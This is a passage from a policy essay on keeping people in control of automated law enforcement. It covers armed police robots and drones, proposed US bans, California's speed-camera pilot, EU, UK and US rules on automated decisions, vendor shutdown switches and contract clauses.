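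The operator should also carry out one step of the process itself, preferably the last. If the town had mailed its own notices, the police sergeant whose cameras ran on the supplier's servers could have prevented the wrong fines just by stopping the post. An agency can practise this once a year by stopping the system without the supplier's help and timing how long it takes.

An operator needs access to the logs even after its contract ends. National Highways is ending its arrangement with Verra Mobility for using the cameras in enforcement. An operator in that position should collect all the records before the contract ends, because it may still need them to find people it wrongly accused years earlier.

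## Limits on robots and drones that can use force

The most important checks on a robot or drone that can use force have to happen before it acts. Appeals, monthly audits and refunds do much to control a system that sends notices, because many of its mistakes can be corrected later. In England, for example, authorities can refund a speeding fine and remove the penalty points years after a camera applied the wrong limit. Such measures come too late for someone a machine has killed or badly injured.

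The law also sets conditions on force that a machine cannot measure. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes three that international standards place on killings by police. The force must be necessary and proportionate, and officers may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Roughly, force is necessary if nothing milder would stop the threat, and proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive for the harm it prevents. Both conditions depend on what would happen if the officer did something else, such as talking, waiting or backing away. No sensor can measure, for example, what a man with a knife would have done if the officer had kept talking.

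### Testing a narrow rule for opening fire

A simpler rule meant to avoid these judgments, such as "fire only at a person holding a gun", could lead a machine to shoot the wrong person. Companies and governments already market video software that they claim can identify weapons, so a machine could at least try to follow such a rule. Suppose a police drone applies it at a shooting in a shopping centre. Before the drone arrives, a bystander tackles the attacker and takes his gun. The drone shoots the bystander, who is now the only person holding a gun.

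The designer can add conditions, but the drone will still get some cases wrong.

| The drone fires only at a person who is | Bystander pointing the captured gun at the attacker | Attacker taking aim before the first shot | Attacker who has fired and is now laying the gun down |
|---|---|---|---|
| holding a gun | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| holding a gun and pointing it at someone | Fires | Fires | Holds fire |
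| holding a gun, pointing it at someone, and has already fired it | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire |

The strictest version spares the bystander, but it lets the attacker take the first shot and would still kill a bystander who had fired once during the struggle. A spoken warning would help somewhat. If the drone ordered everyone to drop their guns and fired only at people who refused, many bystanders would obey. Others would not hear the order over the alarm, or would keep hold of the gun because the attacker was standing a metre away. Human Rights Watch adds that people may not know how to behave in front of a machine, which could mistake their fear for a threat.

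A current AI model that watched the whole struggle on video could probably identify the attacker. But a drone that arrived a minute later would not have seen the struggle and might shoot the bystander. An officer who arrived then might make the same mistake.

A model that makes this kind of judgment would also be very hard to test. As with speed cameras, an agency would need about 3,000 cases without an error to be confident that the error rate was below one in a thousand. A city with ten armed standoffs a year would need 300 years of shadow running to collect them. Simulations are much quicker, but the people who write them will leave out the situations they haven't thought of.

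False alarms would also be a much bigger problem than with traffic cameras, because armed attacks are so rare. Suppose gun-detection software checks 1,000 people a day at each of 1,000 schools, 180 days a year, and mistakes something harmless for a gun once in every million checks. It would raise about 180 false alarms a year.

- 1,000 × 1,000 × 180 = 180 million checks a year
- 180 million ÷ 1 million = 180 false alarms a year

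If one of the schools suffers an armed attack that year and the software detects it, 180 of the 181 alarms will be false. Each false alarm will take a few minutes to dismiss if a person checks it first, but a drone that acts on the alarms by itself will attack 180 people carrying umbrellas or stage props.

### From Dallas to the school drones

In the best-known case of a police robot using force, people made all the decisions. In July 2016, Micah Xavier Johnson shot five police officers dead in Dallas, and during the standoff that followed, police used a robot to detonate explosives that killed him. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that this was the first time police had killed a suspect that way. A New York Times article quoted in Mind Matters' *Questions Dog the Future of Police Robots* (2020) called the robot a "straightforward remote-control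 platform". The case is therefore little guide to autonomous force, but it shows that police can turn an ordinary robot into a weapon by loading it with explosives. A law that covered only purpose-built weapons would not have applied to the Dallas robot.

In late 2022, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that would have let police robots use lethal force in certain circumstances. After a public outcry, they banned such uses instead, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government. EFF describes San Francisco as the first city to change its policy to ban police from using robots for deadly force.

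Less-lethal weapons have a longer history on robots. Amnesty International's *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk* (2015) described companies in the United States, Britain, Jordan, Israel, Spain and elsewhere that were developing robots with such weapons for police, including drones that could apparently fire electric-shock darts or tear gas. A person operated some remotely, while others fired automatically when someone touched them. Amnesty warned that these weapons could still kill or seriously injure people. In the United States, the police-technology company Axon proposed taser-armed drones in response to school shootings, then paused their development after a national backlash.

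In June 2026, EFF reported that another company, Campus Guardian Angel, would pilot drones in schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn. The drones would swarm and distract a school shooter, crash into the shooter, or spray an irritant. EFF objected that nobody had shown this would work on a real attacker, since the demonstrations online mostly involved crashing drones into stationary mannequins. A shooter who fired at a drone could also hit people fleeing behind it.

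Remote control also adds a delay. If the video link and the pilot's reaction together take one second, a pupil running at 4 metres per second will have moved 4 metres before the drone responds. A pilot aiming at a shooter in a crowded corridor could easily hit someone else. Letting the drone steer itself for the last few metres would shorten the delay, but the drone would then be choosing whom it hit.

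The same month, EFF drew attention to podcast remarks by Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, which supplies drones to many American police departments. Bry said Skydio had been wrong to give the impression that it would stop the military from arming its drones, and he called it "misguided" for a technology company to write such bans from an office in Silicon Valley. EFF took this to mean that Skydio would not restrict what any of its customers did. That goes beyond what Bry said, because the question was about the military. But it is fair to worry that police access to armed drones currently depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on law, because companies can drop those commitments at any time.

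In 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and several other robot makers pledged not to weaponize their products, according to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, an article by the law firm Mintz. They have a commercial reason to keep the pledge, since few people would welcome a delivery robot that looked like one they had seen carrying a machine gun.

### Would armed robots reduce force or add to it?

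Governor Gavin Newsom made the best practical case for armed police robots when he vetoed a California bill against them in 2024. Putman's *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones* reports that Newsom's veto message described how police sometimes send a remotely operated robot into a building where an armed suspect is barricaded, using less-lethal force, such as an irritant, to drive the suspect into the open. Without the robot, officers might have to go in themselves, and a frightened officer in a dark hallway may well shoot.

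A 2026 federal bill, the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act, would encourage the use of drones armed with non-lethal weapons such as tasers and require the FAA to create a streamlined approval process for them. The Office of Senator Jim Justice (2026) argues that these drones could protect officers, captives, bystanders and even the suspect.

Police may use force to protect themselves, but Governing points out that a robot doesn't have to fear for its life, so it is unclear when it should be allowed to use force at all. In the best case, officers could let a suspect shoot at the robot while they kept negotiating. This supports sending in robots more than it supports arming them, because an unarmed robot can take gunfire just as well.

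The ACLU argues that police will overuse force if they can apply it remotely and without risk. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, worries that police may be more willing to use force against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them. It adds that weapons can misfire and outsiders can hack the systems. EFF worries about "mission creep", in which equipment bought for extreme cases ends up in everyday use.

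Both sides could be right about the cases they have in mind. Suppose that armed robots prevent two police shootings a year in some state, but police also use them each year against 300 people whom they would otherwise have talked to or left alone. If one in a hundred of those people is seriously injured, the robots cause three serious injuries a year while preventing two shootings. With only 50 extra uses a year, they would cause one serious injury every two years, and most people would probably accept that tradeoff. These numbers are invented, but the argument depends on the number of extra uses, which police could record.

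The Policing Project wants a moratorium on both lethal and less-lethal force by robots. It argues that even supporters of armed robots should want regulation, because one badly handled case could turn the public against every police robot, including those that search for survivors in collapsed buildings. Some barricaded suspects and officers might die because of a moratorium. But unlike a mistaken killing, a moratorium can be reversed when better evidence arrives.

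### The human-rights case against autonomous force

Human-rights lawyers have a separate argument against weapons that choose their own targets. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was the first to warn about them, in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human-rights clinic have since developed the argument most fully. The argument applies to the drone in the shopping centre but not to the Dallas robot, because people chose its target.

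They argue first that a lawful decision to use force depends on cues such as tone of voice and facial expression, and that a machine is unlikely ever to read these as accurately as a person does. One reason they give is that a machine has no emotions and so could not predict other people's. But predicting an emotion doesn't require feeling it, and AI models have become much better at interpreting speech and images. Human Rights Watch partly allows for such progress by writing that a machine might miss important clues "at least at this point". An opponent of autonomous force who relied only on this claim would have to drop the objection if a machine outperformed officers in a fair test. Judging by the arithmetic on standoffs, though, nobody is close to being able to run such a test.

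Dignity is a firmer basis for the objection because it does not depend on what machines can do. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life, and that an algorithm treats the people it targets as data points. One reply is that a panicking officer who shoots someone does not show much respect for that person's dignity either, and that if machines killed fewer innocent people, insisting on human decisions would lead to more deaths. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that soldiers and police also violate human rights, sometimes severely, but answers that people can uphold the rights of others and can face the consequences when they fail. Whether anyone can face the consequences of a machine's act is a question about responsibility. The dignity argument is most persuasive when the decision is to kill. Far fewer people would think that a barrier that closes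 automatically in front of a trespasser violates human dignity.

Human Rights Watch also considers protests, which police may disperse by force only in exceptional circumstances. A machine would have trouble telling violent protesters from peaceful ones. People might also stay home because armed machines were overhead, even if the machines never fired. Better software would not remove this fear, since a more capable weapon could frighten people more.

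In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, took a position on autonomous weapons that covers policing. It recommended that nobody develop or operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment, in war or in peace, unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the weapon.

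Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would apply to police as well as armies, and at least 129 countries support negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening them. But according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. The talks took place under a convention whose 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and activists also blamed the United States.

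The outcome places no limit on police. Talks under this convention have focused on armed conflict, and the possible accord concerns lethal autonomous weapons. Even if countries agree on it in 2028, it may not apply to a drone that sprays an irritant or to a remotely operated robot like the one in Dallas. For now, cities, states and national legislatures have to set the limits on police.

### What the proposed laws would forbid

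American proposals differ on whether they cover only lethal force, whether they cover machines under human control, and whether they apply to the police at all. The table applies several of them to four acts by police.

| Would it stop police from… | killing a suspect with a remote robot, as in Dallas? | driving out a barricaded suspect with tear gas from a remote robot? | letting a drone decide to shoot someone? | letting a drone decide to pepper-spray someone? |
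|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2681 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 93 | No | No | No | No |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York State S3049 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York City's Asimov Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| San Francisco's 2022 ban | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Atlanta's H.A.L.T. Act, as proposed | No | No | Yes | No |
| EFF's demands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

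California's AB 2681 would have made it illegal to manufacture, sell or operate a robot equipped with a weapon, with no exception for police. Both chambers passed it unanimously, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A later bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 93* (2025), would impose fines of $100 to $2,000 for operating an armed robot, but it exempts government officials acting within the scope of their jobs. It therefore wouldn't protect people from armed robots that police use on duty.

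The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), a bill known as H.5444, covers robots that act on commands, sensor data or both, so it applies whether or not a person is at the controls. Its definition of a weapon includes irritants as well as guns and explosives. Almost anyone who made, sold or operated an armed robot would face at least 18 months in custody. The bill would also forbid anyone, including police, from using a robot to physically restrain a person.

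Police could still use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when somebody faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The Daily Hampshire Gazette summarised these exceptions as "bomb disposal or imminent threats", which sounds much broader than the bill. Under the bill, police could have a robot blow open a door to reach a hostage, but they could not use the explosive against the hostage-taker. The exceptions also do not cover using tear gas to drive a suspect out, so H.5444 only partly answers Newsom's objection. A legislature that accepted his example could add an exception for irritants delivered by remote control during a standoff with an armed suspect, if a named commander orders it.

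The training exception appears to contain a drafting error. It allows testing and training for "the uses permitted by clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is the training exception itself, and bomb disposal is in clause (i). Taken literally, the text would let police use an armed robot to destroy a bomb but not practise with the robot first. A program written from the text would apply this mistake, though a judge would probably see what the drafters meant.

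The bill's reporting duty would be useful even to people who oppose the ban. Every quarter, police would have to report each use of an armed robot, with its date, target, objective and legal reason, and the state would publish the reports once a year. The reports would show how often police used the exceptions, which is needed to assess the argument about overuse. People injured by a violation could also sue for damages.

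The Massachusetts House passed H.5444, which would ban armed robots, by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. The bill went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee the next day, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it there at the end of August, a month after the formal session had ended. Boston Dynamics had testified for the Senate's version in 2025, and legislators have filed similar bills in every session since 2017. The near-unanimous House vote suggests that few politicians want to defend armed robots in public, but that has not been enough to get a ban enacted.

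Proposed New York laws differ on whether police may use armed robots. The Responsible Robotics Act, described in Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*, would leave police and the military free to arm their machines. S3049, which applies only to police, would ban weaponized robots, unarmed robots that may cause injury, and robots used for surveillance, according to LegiList's *S 3049* (2025). An earlier bill by the same senator, described by the Tenth Amendment Center (2022), defined robots to include both autonomous and human-operated machines.

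A ban on anything that could cause injury is very wide, since a 300-pound patrol robot or a machine searching rubble for survivors could break someone's foot by rolling over it. A narrower proposal in New York City would forbid the police department to arm its robots or to use any robot in a way likely to cause physical injury, according to Hoodline (2026). SamSearch's *New York City Council Advances Legislation to Ban Armed Police Robots* (2026) reports that council member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced it in April 2026 as the Asimov Act. Two other council members had introduced a similar bill in 2021, which Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended as a model for other cities.

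Atlanta took a narrower approach with its Human Authority over Lethal Technology (H.A.L.T.) Act. Abusaid (2026), in *'Robots with guns'*, describes council member Liliana Bakhtiari's proposal as a ban on police acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight. The council took it up on 19 October, and Ritchie (2026) reported on it under the headline *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott*. As Abusaid describes it, the proposal would have left the Dallas robot legal, because a person gave the order. The ban's reach also depends on what counts as oversight. If it is enough to give a pilot three seconds to press a veto button, a department could buy almost any armed system.

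In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) wrote for EFF on 30 November that many Americans were realising that no laws protected them from armed police drones and robots. San Francisco's ban is an exception, but it covers only deadly force. EFF wants laws that cover both drones and ground robots, whether a person or a computer controls them. These laws would forbid the machines from causing any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets, tasers or deliberate collisions. They would also stop cities from buying armed machines.

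A ban on buying armed drones is easier to check than a ban on using them. An inspector can look in a department's storeroom for a drone, whereas judging whether an officer used one properly means reconstructing the incident. But a purchasing ban achieves little by itself, because police can improvise a weapon, as they did in Dallas with a robot and some explosives. A city that wants to prevent a repeat has to ban using robots for force as well as buying armed ones. If it decides to allow tear gas against barricaded suspects, it should write that down as a narrow exception before the next standoff, so that nobody has to decide under pressure.

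## Laws and purchasing conditions that require human control

A ban on armed police robots only has to state what police may not do. Most enforcement systems are legal, though, and a law about speed cameras or automated debt notices has to keep people in charge of a machine that runs every day. To judge whether such a law, or a purchasing contract with the same aim, will work, it helps to ask who gains power over the system, what information they get, whether they can act in time, and what happens if they don't act in time.

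### California's speed-camera pilot

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023), or AB 645, is a narrow statute with unusually detailed controls. It lets six cities try speed cameras and caps the number in each, with limits of 125 in Los Angeles and 33 in San Francisco. Each city's transport department, not its police, runs the cameras.

| Control | Requirement in AB 645 |
|---|---|
| Policy | The city's governing body adopts a public policy on uses and data before anyone signs a contract for cameras |
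| Threshold | 11 mph over the limit |
| Warnings | Warnings only for the first 60 days on each street, and for a vehicle's first violation at 11 to 15 mph over |
| Fines | $50 for 11 to 15 mph over, $100 for 16 to 25, $200 for 26 or more, $500 for driving at 100 mph or faster; no license points |
| Hardship | 80 percent off for indigent people, who may do community service instead |
| Accuracy | An inspection at least every 60 days and a yearly calibration by an independent laboratory |
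| Appeal | A free review by the agency, then an independent examiner, then a court for a $25 fee |
| Removal | A camera stops after 18 months unless speeds or repeat violations have fallen |
| Expiry | Each program ends after five years or at the start of 2032, whichever comes first |

The city makes the final decision on every notice, and a city employee issues each one. But AB 645 does not specify what the employee must check or for how long. San Francisco sent 28,628 notices and 24,313 warnings in March 2026, according to *Speed Safety Camera Program One Year Review*, a presentation by two of its transport officials (Leng and Hornbostel, 2026). Checking each one for 30 seconds would take about 441 hours, a month's work for nearly three full-time employees.

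Drivers can challenge a notice, but the process is slow. If everyone used the full time allowed, the examiner's decision would arrive 261 days after the city mailed the notice. The owner must also pay the fine before the hearing, unless they can prove they cannot afford it. The agency can cancel a notice for extenuating circumstances at the first review, so a driver who was rushing a patient to hospital can explain that to the agency then.

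An owner gets the recorded speed, a photograph of the license plate and the date of the last calibration. At the hearing, these records count as proof unless the owner produces evidence against them. An owner could not have detected England's camera fault from them, because the recorded speeds were correct.

AB 645's privacy rules would also make such a fault hard to repair. The city must destroy its photographs within 60 days of the end of a case and its administrative records within 120 days. It may keep a record of each vehicle's fine for up to three years. If the city discovered a fault after four years, as in England, it could no longer identify all the drivers it had wrongly fined or recalculate their cases. A better rule would require the city to delete the photographs early but keep the speed, the limit and the software version for as long as anyone might be owed a refund.

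The removal rule is easier to pass than it sounds. A camera may stay if its site meets any one of three tests:

- The 85th-percentile speed, which 85 percent of drivers stay at or below, has fallen.
- The share of vehicles going at least 10 mph over the limit has fallen by 20 percent.
- The number of people with two or more violations there has fallen by 20 percent.

The first test sets no minimum reduction in the 85th-percentile speed. Even if the cameras had no effect, ordinary variation would lower that speed about half the time, so roughly 16 of 33 ineffective cameras would pass. A city can also keep a failing camera longer by adding a bike lane or a speed hump to the street. The city does its own measuring, and AB 645 sets no penalty for leaving a failing camera on.

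San Francisco has not needed this leniency. *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79%* (2026), from the city's transport agency, SFMTA, reports that the share of drivers going at least 10 mph over the limit fell from 11 percent to 2. The agency measured this with tubes laid across the road, so the figure doesn't depend on the vendor's cameras. Lindsey's *18 months in, San Francisco's speed camera pilot proves effective* (2026), published by a pedestrian group that campaigned for the cameras, reports a fall of 84 percent after 18 months. In Oakland, the city's *Oakland Speed Safety Cameras* (2026) reports that the number of vehicles going at least 11 mph over the limit fell by an average of 70 percent across 18 sites.

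Neither figure comes from a comparison with similar streets that had no camera, but drops this large in two cities are unlikely to be a coincidence. The average can still improve when some sites do not. San Francisco's one-year comparison left out six of its 33 cameras because construction or light-rail trains interfered with the counts there. The figures also don't show whether the cameras reduce crashes, which each city must address in an evaluation due by March of its program's fifth year.

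San Francisco also suggests that one notice is enough for most drivers, but its evidence for this is weaker. *More Evidence San Francisco's Enforcement Cameras Reduce Speeding* (Rudick, 2026) quotes the city's 18-month report, which found that about 63 percent of owners who received a notice never received a second. Some of those owners may not have driven past a camera again. The Ricany study is better evidence for the same conclusion because it had a comparison group.

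Fines went up in early 2026 even though speeding had gone down. Leng and Hornbostel report a 10 percent increase over the previous quarter, but that figure includes warnings. Their monthly figures show that notices with a fine rose by 23 percent. SFMTA attributes part of the increase to improvements it made with its vendor so that the cameras catch a greater share of speeders. The city presumably wanted to catch more speeders, but AB 645 does not require anyone to announce such a technical change or test it first, even though this one raised the number of people fined.

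Legislators have expanded the scheme before the final evaluations. They extended it to Malibu and to highway work zones, and in September 2026 the governor signed a bill that adds cameras on Long Beach's stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway (GovBuddy, *SB 1279*, 2026). The National Motorists Association, a drivers' group, objected that the original limits were a negotiated compromise and that legislators had approved the Malibu expansion before the pilot began (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1279*, 2026). San Francisco's supervisors voted 10 to 1 in July to ask for more cameras (Hopkins, *Supervisors urge California to expand S.F. speed-camera program*, 2026), three months before the city published its 18-month results.

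Even so, the expiry date gives legislators power. If they do nothing, the pilot ends and the cameras shut off, whereas opponents of a permanent program would have to win a vote to stop it.

### Europe's rules on automated decisions

The European Union has two main rules on automated law enforcement. The older is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which applies to police and other authorities that deal with crime. It requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them (*CHAPTER II Principles*, 2020, on the UK's legislation website). A national law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

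Article 11 therefore doesn't guarantee that a person checks a case before the machine acts. A country could let cameras issue tickets with no reviewer if its law allowed it and drivers could ask for human review afterwards. A later review may be acceptable for a refundable fine, but it would be little help to someone police had already arrested.

The word "solely" in Article 11 leaves another gap. Investigators took part in many of Michigan's mistaken fraud findings, so on a literal reading the prohibition would not have covered those findings. Judges may close part of this gap. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar rule in the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers most other bodies, including benefits agencies. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. If courts read Article 11 the same way, an agency could not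 avoid the prohibition by having an employee approve the system's decisions without reviewing them.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for uses it classes as high-risk. These include profiling people during criminal investigations, assessing the reliability of evidence, identifying people remotely by their faces, and deciding whether to reclaim public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The agency using a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements come close to the definition of meaningful human control, though the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a case.

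These duties largely do not apply to simple systems. Traffic tickets are not on the high-risk list, and a program that only carries out rules written by people is not AI under the Act. Australia's Robodebt scheme did its damage with an averaging formula simple enough for a spreadsheet. A European agency that used the same formula to reclaim benefits would probably fall outside the Act, even though reclaiming benefits is on the list and the agency's notices could be just as wrong as a neural network's.

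An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Systems on the market before the duties begin get a further grace period, whose scope the amendment clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. An agency that wants human oversight of a system it buys this year therefore has to require it in the contract.

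### Live face recognition in public places

The AI Act's strictest policing rule has applied since February 2025, and the amendment did not delay it. Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which in practice mostly means comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. There are three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
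- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. Police then need permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without permission, but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they have to stop immediately and delete the data and results. Police may not rely on a match alone to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

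This rule does well on all four questions. Somebody outside the police holds the power, receives a written request, and normally decides before the cameras start. A refusal has a definite effect. The rule's main limit is that it doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, which have looser rules. Once the high-risk duties apply, police searching recordings for a convicted person or a suspect will need authorisation within 48 hours. They won't need it for an initial search to identify a potential suspect from objective facts connected to the crime. Most of the wrongful arrests in the United States began with that kind of search.

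The Act also requires two trained people to confirm a face-recognition match separately before anyone acts on it. But national law can exempt police from this requirement as disproportionate, and two people looking at the same grainy picture of a lookalike may both wrongly confirm the match.

### Britain and the United States

Britain used to have a rule much like Article 11. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, which the regulator is revising, explains that police could not take a significant decision by solely automated means unless a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets police automate such decisions by default, though stricter conditions still apply to those that rely on sensitive data, such as biometrics or ethnicity. The Act also gives people a right to be told about the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention.

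The 2025 Act does improve one definition by treating a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a token reviewer should no longer be enough to avoid the safeguards. But police can withhold those safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. The subject may then never learn that the decision was automated, and so could not point out errors to the person reconsidering it.

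The current US federal guidance is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House's budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Many law-enforcement uses qualify by default. Agencies had a year to test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and arrange human oversight and appeals. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system.

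| Question | EU, Article 11 | UK, 2025 Act | US, M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains power? | The national legislature, and a subject who asks for a human | A subject who asks for a human | The agency's own AI officials and reviewers |
| What information do they get? | Whatever national law provides | Notice of the decision, unless police have grounds to withhold it | Test results, an impact assessment and monitoring data |
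| Can they act in time? | Often only after the decision | Only after the decision | Before launch for officials, afterwards for subjects |
| What if the agency doesn't comply? | A regulator or court can step in | A regulator or court can step in | It must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver |

As written, the American rule has the toughest consequence, but the official who can waive it works for the agency that wants the system. People subject to these systems would also struggle to enforce the memorandum in court, because it is an internal instruction. It binds only federal agencies, while cities and states run most of the country's cameras and police drones.

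### Ten rules for police robots

The Policing Project, which wants a moratorium on force by robots, has drafted a broader framework that a state or city could turn into law. Its ten points are roughly these:

1. The law lists the permitted uses of police robots.
2. It limits what data they collect, how long police keep it and how they analyse it.
3. Police disclose the purpose, data and outcome of every deployment.
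4. They announce in advance where patrol robots will go, and why.
5. People decide where a robot goes and how it deals with the public, and an audit log records their commands automatically.
6. Only a human operator, who gives a name and agency, holds a conversation through a robot.
7. An outside official, such as a state attorney general, audits the police regularly.
8. An independent body tests robots that work near people against physical safety standards.
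9. Vendors must be able to disable robots, or some of their features, if an agency misuses them.
10. Injured people can sue, or an independent body can provide a remedy.

The log in point 5 would settle the simplest disputes about responsibility. If a robot followed a teenager home, the log would show whether an officer had ordered it to and, if so, who and when. An automatic log is also better than a report that the same officer writes the next day.

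But a log of human commands contains less as a robot becomes more autonomous. A remotely driven robot might produce a thousand entries in a night, while a patrol robot might produce only one, "patrol the park until 5 am", and then choose every turn itself for six hours. The log therefore also has to record what the robot detected and did, as the camera records described earlier do. The Policing Project would allow a robot to avoid obstacles on its own but asks for a "reasonable degree of control" over its other actions, and concedes that courts have probably not yet defined that.

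The independent tests in point 8 cover only physical safety, such as whether a robot stops before it runs over somebody's foot. For claims about how well a robot works, the vendor only has to supply supporting data. SUPCON would have to show how it arrived at 95 percent accuracy for the Hangzhou robots, but nobody else would have to repeat the measurement. A legislature could easily also require independent tests of accuracy, like those Britain's National Physical Laboratory runs on face recognition.

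The Hangzhou robots would probably break point 6 as well, because they use a language model to answer tourists' questions. The rule seems too strict for a robot giving directions to the station. It makes more sense when the robot is questioning a suspect, who should know whether an officer is on the other end.

### The vendor's switch

Point 9 would give a private company the power to switch off a public service. The case for it is that a vendor can act quickly. If a police department illegally started using its patrol robots to identify people entering a mosque, the vendor could disable the face-recognition feature that afternoon, while a lawsuit could take years.

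However, the vendor would have to be willing to use the switch. Police departments are its customers, and disabling one department's robots would worry the others. Skydio's chief executive has spoken against restricting the company's military customers. A vendor might be much more willing to use the switch over an unpaid bill.

The Policing Project's wording would let a vendor shut down a city's robots for violations of the law or of the "terms of service", which the vendor writes. A company could change those terms, accuse the city of breaking them and shut down the city's robots in the week the contract comes up for renewal. Criminals could also target a remote switch and disable every robot of one model at once. And if a vendor responds to a department's misconduct by disabling a drone that is searching for a lost child, the shutdown harms the child.

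These are reasons to separate the ability to disable a robot from the authority to order that it be disabled. The vendor would keep the ability, but would need an order from a judge or the outside auditor in point 7 to use it. The order would name the feature to disable, so a department could lose face recognition but keep its search-and-rescue drone. Any machine already in the air would land before the order took effect. The vendor could act without an order only to stop an immediate danger, such as a software fault that made robots drive into people, and would have to justify doing so to the auditor within a day.

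The agency also needs its own stop switch, since it will usually notice a malfunction first. Neither party should be able to prevent the other from stopping the robot, but restarting it should require the agency's approval and, after a shutdown for misuse, the auditor's approval too.

### What a contract can add

Statutes mostly bind the agency, while a contract binds the vendor, which may be based in another state or country. A contract can also include details that would look odd in a statute, such as a telephone number that somebody must answer at five in the afternoon. The table lists suggested clauses for problems that have arisen in real or imagined systems.

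| Problem | Clause | If the vendor breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong notices keep going out because nobody at the vendor answers | The vendor halts all notices within 15 minutes of an order from the duty manager, day or night | It pays for every refund after the deadline |
| An update changes how many people the system flags | The vendor runs each new version on a fixed set of old cases and waits for written approval | The agency withdraws the notices and owes no fee for them |
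| Officials cannot explain the system in court | The vendor supplies the calculation in any disputed case, and an engineer to testify | It covers the agency's legal costs |
| Stopping the system is too expensive | The agency owes no minimum fee while a safety stop lasts | The agency can end the contract |

A contract can also give the vendor a financial reason to avoid mistakes. AB 645 forbids cities to pay camera suppliers per notice or with a share of the fines. This removes the incentive to issue more tickets, but a vendor on a flat fee still loses nothing when a ticket is wrong. Suppose the vendor owed the city $50 for each wrong notice, with the number estimated from a random monthly sample. The vendor would owe $49,750 a month for the camera in the earlier example, which produced 995 wrong notices a month. A vendor could avoid the charge by flagging almost nobody, so the contract should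 also set a minimum share of real breaches that the system must detect.

AB 645 sets some purchasing terms by law. Suppliers must keep the data confidential and may not sell or reuse it. In San Francisco, Verra Mobility installs and maintains the cameras and also processes the tickets, according to KQED's *SF Speed Cameras, First in State, Turn On Today*. The law lets a supplier do both if its fee does not depend on the number of notices. A city that wants to pay for processing per notice must hire an unconnected company, which can start only after a city employee has issued the notice. M-25-22, a companion to the federal memorandum, similarly directs agencies to buy AI on terms that let them take their data elsewhere.

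Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. A driver who gets a wrong ticket therefore cannot invoke the 15-minute clause, and a city that wants the revenue may choose not to. A small town may also have to accept the vendor's standard terms. States could help by writing model clauses and requiring every town to use and publish them.

### San Francisco's drones and the missing policy

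AB 645 required San Francisco to adopt a speed-camera policy before it signed a contract. Within the same few years, the city took the opposite approach with police drones and started regular flights first. Lipton and Hussain (2026) write in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that the department began flying drones regularly two years earlier and has since expanded their use beyond its written policy, bypassing local and state oversight.

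Voters gave the police some authority for this in March 2024 by approving Proposition E, which let the department use drones in connection with car chases and try out new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy to the city's supervisors. But a 2021 state law, AB 481, requires a governing body to approve a policy for police drones before officers use them.

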